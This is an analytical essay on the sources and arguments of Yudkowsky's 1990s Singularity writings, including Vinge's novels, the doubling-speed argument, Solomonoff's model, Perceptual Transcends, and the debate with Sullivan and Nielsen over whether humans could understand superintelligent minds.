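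Retrospective accounts can be less specific about which text Yudkowsky read. Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, counts him among people who "found inspiration" in Vinge's Singularity, without naming a text. Vinge did inspire him, but the text matters because on page 47 he would have found the failure of extrapolation and very little else, whereas the essay also covers Good's runaway, several routes to greater minds and whether people could survive them.

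### Two novels

Vinge's novels are the other likely source. In a message that Yudkowsky quoted in September 1998, Finney said he had first learned of the Singularity from *Marooned in Realtime*. Its characters were sealed in stasis fields, where no time passes, when the Singularity happened. They come out to an Earth without people and do not know whether humanity was destroyed by an enemy or turned into something else. Vinge never settles the question. Finney thought the evidence from the character who had lived closest to the event pointed to telepathy-like technology that was joining people into a group mind far more capable than any member.

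Here Vinge followed his own advice about keeping the superhuman offstage. In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, he brought it closer by imagining a galaxy divided into Zones of Thought, where different natural laws limit how well minds and machines can work. Intelligence is impossible in the Unthinking Depths, around the galactic core. Earth lies in the Slow Zone, where people can think but nothing can travel faster than light. The Beyond, further out, has faster-than-light ships and much better machines. The Transcend, the outermost zone, is home to the Powers, godlike intelligences that usually lose touch with lesser species within about ten years.

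The plot begins when human researchers explore an ancient data archive at the edge of the Transcend. They believe they are being careful, but they wake the Blight, a malign superintelligence that takes over whole civilisations and can kill other Powers. One of its victims is Old One, a Power that had been using a man called Pham Nuwen as its agent. A ship escapes from the archive carrying a device called Countermeasure. In the end Pham uses the device to push the Slow Zone outwards over the Blight, which cannot think there, but this also strands countless other civilisations.

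According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Transcendence*, Pham has to lose his direct connection to the Power before readers can believe in him as a human being. Vinge could not put a Power at the centre of the action, even in a galaxy designed for the purpose.

### Power, Beyond and Transcend

Yudkowsky was using vocabulary from *A Fire Upon the Deep* by 2 December 1996, when he wrote of "the Powers" and "the Beyond". Taken together and with their capital letters, the terms clearly come from the novel, though any one of the words alone would be weak evidence. Transcendence, for example, was an old theme in science fiction, and *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* traces it through Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* (1953) and Greg Bear's *Blood Music* (1985).

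Yudkowsky could have picked up the words in a few days of reading the Extropians' list, without reading the novel itself. The Extropians already alluded to it freely. Sullivan, for example, had been signing his messages "Twirlip of Greymist", after Twirlip of the Mists, an alien who posts baffling messages to the novel's galactic network. Yudkowsky's complaint about Vinge's smarter-than-human characters suggests wider reading, but he could have been thinking of the stories in *True Names*. He certainly knew the novel well by 1998, when he discussed its plot in detail in "Singularity Analysis".

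By then he had also given the words new uses. The Transcend in the novel is a region of space, but in "Singularity Analysis" Yudkowsky describes a *Transcend Point* in the growth of a single seed AI. He relates the AI's computing power, efficiency and intelligence. Its computing power is fixed in the short term, but greater intelligence lets it improve its own code, which makes it more efficient and so more intelligent again. If each round of improvement brings a smaller gain than the last, the process dies out, and the AI has met a bottleneck. At the Transcend Point, each gain in intelligence leads to another at least as large, or large enough to keep the process going. He expected an AI to reach this point when it came to understand its own architecture. He had made a similar adaptation in "Staring", where a "Perceptual Transcend" is a step in understanding.

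The term "Power" changed less. In the Transcend Point discussion, Yudkowsky says that a full-fledged Power might be able to write a program capable of reaching the Singularity on a Mac Plus, a home computer from 1986, though no human or seed AI could. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, from 2000, he asks whether enhancement would stop at "superintelligences or Powers or somewhere beyond", which places a Power above an ordinary superintelligence. He also borrowed some shorthand from "True Names". As an example of a transhuman mind that ran very slowly for lack of computing power, he wrote just "Mailman", after a mysterious character in that novella who takes a long time to reply.

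### Sixteen Zone Barriers

Yudkowsky did not believe in the Zones, but he named a category after them. A *Zone Barrier* is anything that would let ordinary humans and superintelligences exist side by side, or would keep the two apart. He lists sixteen in "Singularity Analysis", including "both plausible and science-fictional" ones. For most, he names a novel or story that shows what the resulting world would be like. He rates each one in words on the following scale, with slight variations in phrasing.

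| Rating | Zone Barriers |
|---|---|
| Moderate probability | *Leakage*: superintelligences leave our universe. *Life is meaningless*: they conclude that no goal has value, and stop acting. |
| Low probability | *The Mortal/Singularity Compact*: they set aside a little capacity for their makers. *The Archive*: earlier versions of upgraded people go on running. |
| Slightly plausible | *The simulation*: our world is a computer simulation, and a Singularity may not be allowed. *The Embrace of Tides*: they prefer to live near strong gravity. *Bottlenecks*: the growth of intelligence stalls partway. |
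| Very slightly plausible | *Synchronization*: all humanity advances together. *The Pause*: whoever controls nanotechnology calls a halt. *Lost souls*: people die but have immortal souls. *Conflicts between Powers*: rivals block one another's interference. *Weird motivations*: superintelligences keep arbitrary goals. |
| Not plausible | *The best of all worlds*: our world is already the ultimate good. *Zones of Thought*: thought above a certain level works only at the galaxy's edge. *Basic upper limit*: nothing much smarter than people can exist. *In silence and quiet*: they choose not to interfere. |

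In the entry on the Zones of Thought, Yudkowsky admires the "wonderful audacity" with which Vinge rules that Transcendent thought can occur only on the fringes of the galaxy. He calls this an ad hoc way to put mortals and Powers in the same story, and says he cannot see how it would happen outside fiction. He still offers a possible explanation, which is that thought might need a substance he calls "eganite", and beings at the centre of the galaxy might be using it all up. The Zones would then be the outline of a single enormous mind, and the Blight would be stealing eganite. This is a fan's playful speculation more than an argument, but it shows how closely he had read the book.

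His objection seems to be that nothing in known physics suggests such a limit. *Leakage* does better because it gives the superintelligences a reason to go. If our universe suits them badly and they can easily escape it, any new superintelligence will soon leave, perhaps leaving a few artefacts behind. Yudkowsky describes the result as "*Marooned in Realtime*, possibly with some interesting toys added." The match is loose, because in Vinge's novel humanity disappears and only people who were in stasis remain, while in *Leakage* the superintelligences leave and humanity stays. But in both, ordinary people inherit a world that greater minds have vacated. In the same list, Yudkowsky dismisses one of Vinge's novels and gives another the highest rating.

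Yudkowsky's idea of the *Compact*, which does not come from Vinge, is that superintelligences everywhere agree to give a quintillionth of their capacity to the species that made them. They would do so because about one species in a quintillion could check how earlier superintelligences had behaved before creating its own, and might decide not to create one if they had betrayed their makers. The humans would live on in something like the world of Greg Egan's *Permutation City*, a novel about people who exist as software, until they were intelligent enough to choose whether to join the Singularity. Yudkowsky gives the idea a low probability, and he does not estimate whether so small a chance of being found out would restrain a superintelligence.

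*Conflicts between Powers* starts from a question that Pham Nuwen asks in *A Fire Upon the Deep*, whether "the big boys have wars". Yudkowsky imagines rival superintelligences that each want Earth to take a different path and spend their efforts blocking one another. Breakthroughs depend on rare accidents, such as the birth of an Einstein, and these would be the easiest events to prevent. Technology would advance slowly, without geniuses or lucky breaks but also without Hitlers, until the Singularity became inevitable. He had invented this universe for a story, and he noticed a problem with applying it to Earth, which has had both Einsteins and Hitlers.

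Yudkowsky's ratings are rough. He labeled *Bottlenecks* "slightly plausible", but a few lines later he called the idea of slightly superhuman beings who stay that way an "improbability verging on blasphemy". He had in mind both a technical possibility, which he took seriously in his answer to More, and a habit of novelists that annoyed him. His example was John Barnes's *Mother of Storms*, whose enhanced characters he thought no smarter than the hero of an old space adventure.

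In his reply to Finney on 12 September 1998, Yudkowsky explained why most of Vinge's fiction doesn't need a Zone. "Bookworm, Run!", "True Names" and the series that includes *Marooned in Realtime* are all about enhanced animals or people, and only *A Fire Upon the Deep* has Powers that are purely AI. Enhancement works in a two-step cycle, in which better technology improves people, who then have to invent the next technology. That takes time, which Yudkowsky called "Great for *stories*". An AI that rewrites itself has a one-step cycle and would overwhelm the plot, so a writer who wants one needs "a great big Zone" to hold it back.

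Yudkowsky expected, because of the same difference in speed, that AI would bring about the Singularity in the real world before enhanced humans could. He had written guides to enhancing human intelligence through neurosurgery, but the methods needed years of lead time and would have to begin in infancy to be fully effective. He thought a few specially enhanced people might help write the last lines of code, but that people would not themselves be the Singularity.

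## What "Staring into the Singularity" argued

Yudkowsky announced "Staring into the Singularity" as an attempt to impress on readers how incomprehensible smarter minds would be. Vinge had supported this claim mostly with analogies, while Yudkowsky tried to explain why it should be true. He argued that thinking machines would speed themselves up without limit, and that a smarter mind would think with building blocks no human brain could hold. He also gave reasons for hurrying towards the Singularity. In his letter about nanotechnology, written ten days after the announcement, he said the page answered "Why?", "What?", "How?" and "When?", though probably not correctly.

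Yudkowsky's definition of smartness and his account of a step he called a Perceptual Transcend certainly date from 1996, because he copied both passages of the essay into a message to the Extropians list on 3 December. The argument from speed is also that old, since he used nearly the same words on the list in November. He opens version 1.2.5, from May 2001, with this argument, asking how quickly computers will improve once AIs have taken over the work of improving them.

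### Two years, one year, six months

Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, copied the later version of the speed argument onto her blog. Yudkowsky first says that computing speed doubles every two years, then restates this as every two years of work, and finally as every two *subjective* years of work, meaning years as the researchers experience them. The three statements are equivalent as long as the researchers are human. Once the researchers are programs, each doubling takes half as much clock time as the one before, as in the letter about nanotechnology.

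The letter began with a doubling of eighteen months and reached infinity in three years. Starting from two years, the series adds up to four:

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

After n doublings, the researchers run 2ⁿ times faster than at the start, and 4 − 4/2ⁿ years have passed.

| Doublings | Time since computers matched people | Speed | Work done, in subjective years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 times | 2 |
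| 2 | 3 years | 4 times | 4 |
| 3 | 3.5 years | 8 times | 6 |
| 10 | 34 hours short of 4 years | about 1,000 times | 20 |
| 20 | 2 minutes short of 4 years | about 1 million times | 40 |

On this arithmetic, speed passes every finite limit by the end of the fourth year. Yudkowsky's series is closer to what mathematicians mean by a singularity than the "exponential runaway" Vinge wrote of in 1993, because an exponential curve is finite on every date.

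Yudkowsky had already used the series against Hanson on 16 November 1996, two days before he announced the essay. He had claimed that everything goes to infinity because smarter beings are better at inventing still smarter ones. Hanson replied that the task might get harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each step, and that nobody knew enough to rule this out. Yudkowsky answered that no extra intelligence was needed, because "all you need is recursive Moore's Law". Moore's Law is the observation that computing power doubles at regular intervals.

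This answer works for most tasks, because researchers with unlimited subjective time would eventually finish anything that takes a finite amount of work. But making computers faster is also a task, and Yudkowsky assumed that each doubling of speed would take two subjective years. If each doubling took 50% more work than the one before, the clock times would be 2, 1.5, 1.125 years and so on, and speed would become infinite after eight years instead of four. If each took twice as much work, every doubling would take two years by the clock, and speed would never become infinite. So Hanson's question applies to the speed argument too. Years later, Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* identified "returns on cognitive reinvestment" as the key issue, which is close to what Hanson had asked.

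Faster thought would also do little to speed up the construction of a chip factory. If every doubling needed at least a month of physical work, computers could still become about 4,000 times faster each year, but their speed would stay finite. Yudkowsky knew the sum was a caricature. In the nanotechnology letter he called it too optimistic, because a dish of bacteria does not outweigh the world in four days, and too pessimistic, because bacteria cannot think. Bacteria stop doubling when they run out of food, and computers might also run out of something they need, but thinking machines might find better ways to improve than doubling their speed.

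### 2021 or 2025

In the later version, Yudkowsky tells readers to plug in current computing speeds, the doubling time and an estimate of the brain's processing power, and says that "the numbers match in: 2021". He adds that he would like to do it sooner. The philosopher of mind David Chalmers cites this as a 1996 prediction of a singularity by 2021 in *The Singularity* (2010), an article he wrote to bring the subject to academic philosophers. But the dated letter of 28 November 1996 gives 2025.

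The two years may come from a single calculation, since by the letter's figures computers match the brain in late 2021, about three years before the Singularity. If "the numbers match" refers to the year when computers equal the brain, 2021 could have been in the essay from the beginning, and Chalmers would have mistaken the date of human equivalence for the date of the Singularity. This is only an inference from the arithmetic, so 2021 can safely be attributed to the 2001 version but not to the 1996 one. Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky no longer endorsed the estimate or the argument from hardware trends.

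### Solomonoff's infinity point

Chalmers traces the argument from speed to Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher in artificial intelligence. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that the cost of computing halves about every four years, and that the rate of improvement depends on the number of computer scientists working on it. Under these assumptions, machines as able as the whole human community of computer scientists would double the workforce, and the cost would then halve in two years.

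He put this into two equations. Let c be the size of the community, people and machines together, with the human community counting as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the yearly spending on artificial researchers. Then

dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac

where A is a constant that gives the usual four-year halving when c stays at 1. In the first equation, money buys researchers, and it buys more of them as computing gets cheaper. In the second, more researchers make computing get cheaper faster. Together they give

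dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because of the squared term, making an already large community ten times larger makes it grow about a hundred times faster, and c reaches infinity in a finite time. At his suggested level of spending, enough to buy a tenth of the human community's capacity per year at starting prices, this takes about eleven years. Spending ten times as much shortens it to between four and five years.

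Solomonoff warned that infinities in science usually mean that the equations have stopped being valid. He predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years. He was also mostly modelling a growing number of researchers, while Yudkowsky imagined the same researchers thinking faster. Still, the mathematics is similar enough that Yudkowsky was wrong to claim in 1997 that he was the first to continue the calculation to infinity, though he may not have known of Solomonoff's article, which appeared in a management journal. Chalmers recalls in *The Singularity: A Reply*, his answer to critics, that he first saw the combination of growing speed and growing intelligence on Yudkowsky's website in 1997.

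Solomonoff did not infer a prediction horizon from his runaway. He hoped that intelligent machines would explain each new technology in terms people could understand, and he thought people would be foolish to use any technology the machines could not explain. He even expected the machines to improve social forecasting, since they would have better models and more computing power.

### Why speed was not enough

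Yudkowsky's doubling series alone leads only to what Vinge called weak superhumanity. After twenty doublings, the researchers think a million times faster than people, like the prisoner in Vinge's example, but they have done only forty subjective years of work, so they could still be ordinary computer scientists near the end of a long career.

Chalmers argues that an explosion of speed and an explosion of intelligence are logically independent. He then combines them by supposing that every two subjective years a machine can build a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. Within four years of clock time there would be infinitely many generations, and both speed and intelligence would grow without limit. But the 10 per cent gain in intelligence is an extra assumption, and it is the gain that matters for Vinge's horizon. Yudkowsky needed some account of what it is to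 be smarter, as opposed to faster.

### The definition of smartness

He defined smartness by what a mind finds obvious, what it finds obvious in retrospect, what it can invent and what it can comprehend. Behind this is a picture of thought as construction. The smallest units, which a mind takes in without breaking them down further, are its *semantic primitives*. It combines them into larger *semantic structures*, such as a plan, a proof or a computer program. The four abilities then fit into a table:

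| | The mind can produce it unaided | The mind can recognise it once shown |
|---|---|---|
| Primitives | Obvious | Obvious in retrospect |
| Structures built from them | Inventable | Comprehensible |

Yudkowsky wrote that the difference between the two columns is "somewhat like the difference between P and NP", two classes of problem in computer science. A computer can solve problems in P reasonably quickly, even as they grow larger. For problems in NP, it can quickly check a proposed solution, though finding one may be much harder. For example, checking a school timetable only requires looking for clashes, but drawing up one without clashes can take a very long time. Similarly, far more people can follow a good proof than could have thought of it.

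The comparison is loose, as "somewhat like" suggests. P and NP describe how the work of solving a problem grows with its size, whatever machine does it, while Yudkowsky was describing the limits of particular minds. But the distinction between inventing and comprehending is useful without the comparison. Sullivan, who disagreed with Yudkowsky about the Singularity, thanked him for the two terms and said he was "very happy" to be able to use them.

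### Perceptual Transcends

A Perceptual Transcend moves everything in the lower row of the table up one row. Whatever the mind could comprehend becomes obvious in retrospect, and whatever it could invent becomes obvious. In Yudkowsky's words, the structures of one generation "become the semantic primitives of the next".

People do something like this on a small scale. The first few odd numbers always add up to a square. For example, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16, which is 4 × 4. Someone new to this might prove it with several lines of algebra and would have to hold each line in mind while reading the next. But sixteen dots drawn in a square can also be divided into L-shaped layers around one corner. The layers contain 1, 3, 5 and 7 dots, and each layer turns one square into the next larger one. After seeing the drawing a few times, a person sees the whole proof at once instead of going through steps,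 and can use it as one step in a longer argument.

Yudkowsky imagined this happening to everything at once. He wrote that a mind one Perceptual Transcend from now would perceive the whole of human knowledge "in a single flash of experience", as people now take in a picture. It could then build new structures, using whole theories as people use single ideas. For example, it might construct an argument of a thousand steps, each a proof that would take a person a thousand lines to write out. The argument would be ordinary to that mind, but a human reader would have a million lines to get through and would probably forget the first proofs long before reaching the last.

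This explanation of why greater minds would be incomprehensible is Yudkowsky's main addition to Vinge. It also fills a gap in Vinge's example of the speeded-up dog, because Vinge did not say what rewiring the dog's mind would involve. Yudkowsky suggested that, "given a hell of a lot of computing power", an engineer could automate any structure so that the mind had it as a ready-made primitive. Enough speed could therefore make a mind qualitatively different.

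A rough calculation shows how much speed this might take. A mind with 1,000 primitives can form 10³⁰ sequences of ten. At 10¹⁷ operations per second, Yudkowsky's 1996 figure for the brain, trying each one once would take over 300,000 years. A mind running a million times faster would need about four months. But each extra primitive in the sequence multiplies the work by a thousand, so brute force soon fails again, as the comparison with NP would suggest. Making everything inventable obvious is therefore far harder than making everything already known obvious. To do it, Yudkowsky was relying on either the nearly unlimited computing power he predicted in his speed argument or some cleverer method that he did not describe.

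Yudkowsky did see some of the gaps. He called it "an open question" whether anyone could invent a qualitatively new layer of structures on top of the new primitives. If not, he thought, one could still make a Power by building the old kinds of structure from the new primitives, and that Power should then be able to evolve better kinds. The worst case he considered was a world in which progress was fully automatic and no conscious creativity remained. He supposed that people in that world could always go back to being mortal.

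Yudkowsky presented the idea as a model of *a* Singularity and "not the" Singularity. He wrote that he had come up with it in perhaps thirty seconds, so the Powers could probably do better. The day before, he had told the list that the Singularity would be "at least" what he saw. In this respect, his claim of incomprehensibility was a lower bound. If even the first improvement he could think of put a mind beyond human understanding, the real ones would put it further beyond. That is a sensible way to argue about something one cannot picture, but the bound depends on whether the mechanism is sound. He also wrote that human brains could simulate the new primitives only "through billions of years of labor", and Sullivan answered that people could then understand a Power in principle.

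### Very large numbers

The 2001 version also has a passage on very large numbers, which may have been written earlier. Yudkowsky uses the computer scientist Donald Knuth's arrow notation, in which each added arrow repeats the previous operation. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is an exponential tower of about 7.6 trillion 3s. He then turns to Graham's number, an upper limit that the mathematician Ronald Graham found for the answer to a problem in combinatorics, which is so large that even the number of arrows needed to express it is too large to write down.

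Yudkowsky used these numbers to make readers notice how little they grasp when they use words such as "infinite" or "transhuman", not to forecast anything. Most people's sense of hugeness stops growing well before 3↑↑3, so everything larger feels much the same to them. He wanted readers to suspect that their idea of a superintelligence had stopped growing in the same way, at about the level of a very clever person.

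This is an effective warning about the imagination but a much weaker argument that greater minds are beyond knowledge. Nobody can picture Graham's number, but mathematicians know a good deal about it. They have proved, for example, that it is a multiple of 3 and that its last digit is 7.

### "Which axis would you like that optimized on?"

Eric Watt Forste, another member of the Extropians list, objected to the definition of smartness within a day. He wrote on 4 December 1996 that Yudkowsky was offering "a measure of smartness" without proposing any way to measure anything, which looked to him like "hot air". He also suspected that "intelligence" covers a cluster of distinct skills that nobody had yet separated.

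Yudkowsky drew on his knowledge of testing computers. There was no general benchmark even for a desktop workstation, and when someone asked him to optimise a system, he had to ask on which axis. Better performance on one axis nearly always meant worse performance on another. A Perceptual Transcend would be an improvement on every axis at once, which was so difficult in complex systems that he thought most such improvements happened by accident.

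Yudkowsky replied the same day that his definition allowed for many kinds of primitive, including visual images, motor skills and causal links. One person might be good at rotating mental images but bad at movement, while another might trace single causal links well but be unable to form long chains. He proposed a Rubik's Cube as a probable test of the visual skill and the SAT, the American college entrance exam, as a test of tracing single causal links. On the missing benchmark, he replied that his newer computer still beat his old Mac Plus. He said he knew about trade-offs because he had invented Algernon's Law, which holds that any major enhancement of human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage.

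The argument continued in private until 5 December, when Yudkowsky moved it back to the list with his next reply. His correspondent had objected that the claim about the SAT was "backed up by exactly nothing", and that there was no general problem-solving skill. Yudkowsky's evidence about the SAT was his own case. He had scored extremely high on it at eleven, his IQ was much less unusual, and he was good at causal analysis. One person's scores cannot establish what a test measures, and he had to assume that causal analysis set him apart.

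He did better with the general skill. He called smartness a useful abstraction and offered a working definition, in which one system is smarter than another if it can solve more problems, or solve them more elegantly. This does not settle how to compare two people with different strengths, because the answer depends on which problems one counts. But the comparison between his two computers suggests that nobody needs a common scale when one system is better on every axis that anybody cares about. Yudkowsky's Powers were supposed to be that far above people, so he could have conceded most of Forste's point about separate skills.

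Conceding the point about trade-offs would have been harder for Yudkowsky. Algernon's Law suggests why evolution has not already made people much smarter, but it does not show that a designer could improve every ability at once. He also had to assume that more computing power would let a mind get better at one skill without getting worse at another.

Philosophers have not refuted the objection either. Chalmers admits that his own argument requires that intelligence exists and can be compared between systems, which he assumes for simplicity. When the philosopher Daniel Dennett complained that any measure people devise will be too human-centred, Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about.

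### The Interim Meaning of Life

On 3 December Yudkowsky gave his reasons for the Interim Meaning of Life, the rule that people should reach the Singularity as fast as possible. He argued that people do most things for the sake of something else. Someone crosses the room to get a tissue, and wants the tissue to stop an itch. If another tissue is already at hand, the walk is pointless, so it is useful for a mind to question its goals. Such questioning usually ends at a desire that came from evolution or upbringing, and he thought that evolution had produced these desires without justifying them. He used "the Meaning of Life" to mean a goal that justifies itself and does not depend on any other. He compared it to the First Cause, which has no cause before it.

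Yudkowsky had not been able to find this goal, but a smarter mind might, so he had a reason to help create one. He condensed this into "Find the Meaning via Singularity". One can follow this rule without knowing what the Meaning is.

His correspondent objected that "self-justifying" is an empty term, because justification is a relation between two different things. Yudkowsky answered that reference is also a relation, yet some sentences refer to themselves and others do not. This shows that the term can have a meaning, but not that any goal fits it. He had also told Forste that there might be several distinct classes of self-justifying goals, but did not say what to do if they conflicted. Sullivan did not expect an answer to the question and wrote only, "The universe exists. Life lives and breeds."

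Even if there is an answer, the rule supports creating a greater mind more strongly than it supports hurrying. Someone who does not know what is valuable also does not know what a rushed Singularity might destroy. Hurrying makes sense only if delay is more dangerous, or if the greater minds can be trusted to do right. Yudkowsky trusted them because he expected the Powers to be ethical.

On 2 December he applied the rule by sorting problems into two groups. The nature of consciousness, intelligence amplification, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence were "pre-Singularity" problems, which people should work on now. Whether the Singularity was a good thing, whether the Powers would be ethical and whether anyone could revive frozen bodies were "post-Singularity" problems, which needed answers only as far as they affected present action. He thought three brief replies to these were enough: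 "Almost certainly", "of course", and "consider the alternative".

Yudkowsky considered longer discussion futile because transhumans would solve such problems "in seconds". As evidence, he described writing a program to simulate Life, apparently the well-known simulation of cells on a grid, when he felt his creative abilities had switched off. It took him days and kept crashing. After his abilities returned, he removed the bugs, simplified the program and doubled its speed in about fifteen minutes. He asked readers to imagine that difference a few hundred times larger. The story fairly illustrates how much ability can vary, but debugging a program is a clearly defined task. People have to face the question of whether the Singularity is good before they create the minds that might answer it.

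Yudkowsky's first priority was practical intelligence enhancement, ahead of artificial intelligence, because he doubted that an unenhanced human could design anything as complex as an AI. It annoyed him when list members associated the Singularity with sitting back and waiting. "I'm saying that we should make transhumans ASAP", he wrote, and he could not see how anyone concluded from this that they should do nothing. This sense of duty was his other addition to the ideas of Vinge, who in 1993 had presented the Singularity as something people probably could not prevent and might not survive.

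At least one reader took the essay as a possible reason to retire rather than a call to work. In August 1997, in *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0*, Yudkowsky (1997) recalled a warning, which he attributed to the transhumanist Anders Sandberg, that the Singularity could lead to "cultishness, and passivity". Yudkowsky had found it unbelievable that anyone could read about the Singularity and then just wait for it, but a professor he knew had now read "Staring", liked it and said, "Perhaps I'll retire".

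## Whether a human mind could understand a greater one

Damien Sullivan did not believe that any mind could be beyond human understanding. He gave his reasons in *PHIL: Counter-Yudkowsky*, a November 1996 post to the Extropians list, and the argument continued, with long pauses, into 1998. He and Yudkowsky agreed that minds far more capable than people were possible, but disagreed about whether a person with unlimited time and paper could make sense of one.

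Sullivan started from a picture in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, in which a square represents all truths and a branching tree inside it represents the ones a formal system can prove. He supposed that the tree was all human knowledge, and that a newborn Power found every branch obvious, as it would after one of Yudkowsky's Perceptual Transcends. The Power could quickly explore several more layers of branches, but it would still be inside the square. Sullivan thought a broad-minded person with enough time could well follow it to those layers.

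### Following every step

His main reason came from the mathematics of computing. In 1936 Alan Turing described an idealised machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, looking up each move in a finite table of rules. He proved that a single "universal" machine can imitate any other if it has the other machine's table on its own tape. A patient person with a pencil can follow such a table too. Sullivan's argument then goes roughly as follows:

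1. A person with enough time and paper can carry out any computation.
2. A greater mind that runs on a computer is a computation.
3. A person could therefore carry out, step by step, everything that mind does.
4. Anyone who can carry out a process step by step can understand it.
5. People could therefore understand any such mind.

Anyone who expected AI to bring about the Singularity could hardly deny that a greater mind might be a computation. Sullivan made this point in July 1998 when he said, "if the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer." It seemed slightly incoherent to him to use Turing's results to argue that AI was possible and then expect the AI to go beyond them.

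Sullivan had an explanation for why Yudkowsky felt otherwise. Hofstadter's book describes three programming languages. BlooP can repeat an operation only up to a limit the programmer sets beforehand, FlooP can repeat it indefinitely, and GlooP would be more powerful than either. But FlooP can express anything a Turing machine can compute, so GlooP is probably a myth. Yudkowsky had said he felt awe when he read Hofstadter. Sullivan compared him to BlooP admiring FlooP and wrongly concluding that there must be a GlooP. He suggested that ability might instead "plateau at some universal point", which some people had already reached.

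Sullivan accepted that Powers could be vastly better than people at inventing things, and that some ideas could be too large for a human memory. He considered the latter a difference in quantity, like that between a computer with 16 megabytes of memory and one with 4 kilobytes, rather than a difference in kind, like that between a computer and a wristwatch. He also expected that a detailed understanding of a greater mind might be obsolete by the time anyone reached it. His "very vague thesis", as he called it, was that all undamaged human beings, and all other thinking beings, can comprehend the same things.

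The weak step is the fourth, that carrying out a process amounts to understanding it. Turing's theorem is about what a machine can compute, not what it can understand.

### Simulating is not understanding

In his first reply, on 30 November 1996, Yudkowsky imagined someone without a visual cortex, who could not picture a flat surface or even remember what seeing was like. He thought this person could comprehend a picture by M. C. Escher, an artist known for impossible buildings, but "only intellectually", as a puzzle about which parts are consistent with which others. He thought a human with unlimited memory might, after billions of lifetimes, reach a similar "distant causal comprehension" of some things that Powers invent offhand. He added that he had a "totally irrefutable answer", but that it was too early to give it.

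Three days later Yudkowsky called Turing's equivalence between machines "practically irrelevant" to a task that long. Sullivan answered that a dog can run for a billion years without ever thinking like a human, so if a person could eventually think like a Power, the gap between people and Powers was not like the gap between dogs and people.

One of the two was judging what is possible in principle, and the other what anyone could do in practice. The gap is large. Yudkowsky's 1996 estimate for the brain was 10¹⁷ operations per second, so a person working through one operation every second would need about three billion years to simulate one second of another human's thought. Simulating a Power would take even longer. Yet people understand each other fairly well without simulating anyone's neurons, so understanding does not require simulation.

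In "Singularity Analysis" (1998), Yudkowsky argued that simulating something is not enough to understand it. A dog trained to push the tokens of a Turing machine around would learn nothing about the computation. In the same way, he wrote, he could simulate all of a reader's neurons by hand and probably never glimpse one of the reader's thoughts. He distinguished four abilities, which he called representing, noticing, understanding and inventing. For example, a chess player may remember where every piece stands without noticing that a knight is shielding the king, and may notice this without understanding why the knight cannot move. Devising an attack that exploits the knight's position requires the fourth ability, inventing.

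The dog resembles the man in the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room" thought experiment of 1980, who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without knowing any Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program cannot produce understanding. Yudkowsky could not accept this conclusion, because he expected programs to think. He needed only the narrower point that whoever carries out the steps may not understand what the whole process understands. Searle's critics make the same point about the man in the room, and it is enough to defeat Sullivan's fourth step.

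### The complexity barrier

Yudkowsky also replied that Sullivan's claim was, mathematically speaking, "flat wrong". He considered a computation whose output no Turing machine with fewer than a quintillion (10¹⁸) states can produce. A person with unlimited paper could simulate it, but the brain has only about 10¹⁴ synapses, so he argued that it could not represent the behaviour of the whole process and could comprehend only tiny parts of it. This argument was part of what he called the *complexity barrier*, the existence of processes that a human brain cannot understand.

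A Turing machine's states are more like lines in its table of rules, and each needs its own description. An 18-digit counter has 10¹⁸ states in a different sense, and a child can understand it. If the Turing machine uses two symbols, each state has two rules, and each rule needs about 60 binary digits just to name the next state. The whole table then takes over 10²⁰ binary digits, or more than a million for every synapse in the brain. Nobody can shorten the description by much, because no smaller machine can produce the same output. Yudkowsky was therefore right that a brain could not hold it.

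This shows less than he wanted, because most outputs that have no short description are noise. A long enough random string of digits meets his condition exactly. Nobody could hold all of it in mind, but it contains no deep idea. Yudkowsky himself thought it "questionable" whether real superintelligences would deal in information of this size.

Yudkowsky put more weight on short programs that people could memorise and still not understand. To get the most computing out of the least code, a programmer has to move every repeated pattern into a smaller piece that the rest of the program can use. This shortens the program but removes the repetition that would help a reader. He thought people might be unable to understand a model with only a few dozen parts if the parts interacted in too many ways on too many levels.

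Very small programs can be this hard. In 1989 two German programmers found a Turing machine with five states and only ten rules that runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops. Mathematicians suspected that no machine of the same size could run longer and still stop, and an online collaboration proved it in 2024. This supports Yudkowsky, because people could memorise the rules in a minute but took 35 years to settle the question. It also gives Sullivan some support, because people did settle it, with help from computers, and others can check the proof.

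### Why a gas is easier than its molecules

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing, objected to Sullivan's thesis on different grounds. Turing's theorem places no limit on the time and material a computation can use. In July 1998 Nielsen pointed out that a quantum computer with a few hundred qubits, its basic units of information, could probably do things that no ordinary computer could simulate, even one using all the resources of the observed universe. A general description of 300 qubits takes about 10⁹⁰ numbers, far more than the number of atoms in the observed universe. If human brains are ordinary computers, then there are possible thoughts that no human could follow step by step, even with all the paper there could ever be.

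Nielsen still thought people might be able to say something about such machines. The next day he gave the example of Peter Shor, who had devised a quantum method for factoring large numbers. When the numbers are large, no person can follow in detail what a quantum computer running it does, yet Shor invented the method and proved that it works. Nielsen hoped for a similar abstract framework for superintelligence, and compared it to thermodynamics, which gives general laws for systems whose detailed mechanics nobody can follow.

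A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, so it is far larger than Yudkowsky's quintillion-state process. Yet we can predict that its pressure will double if it is squeezed into half the space at the same temperature, without knowing where any molecule is. The random motions of so many molecules nearly cancel out, so the pressure varies from its average by only about one part in a hundred billion. Noise can be regular in the same way. Almost exactly a tenth of a quintillion random digits will be sevens, even though nobody could memorise the whole sequence.

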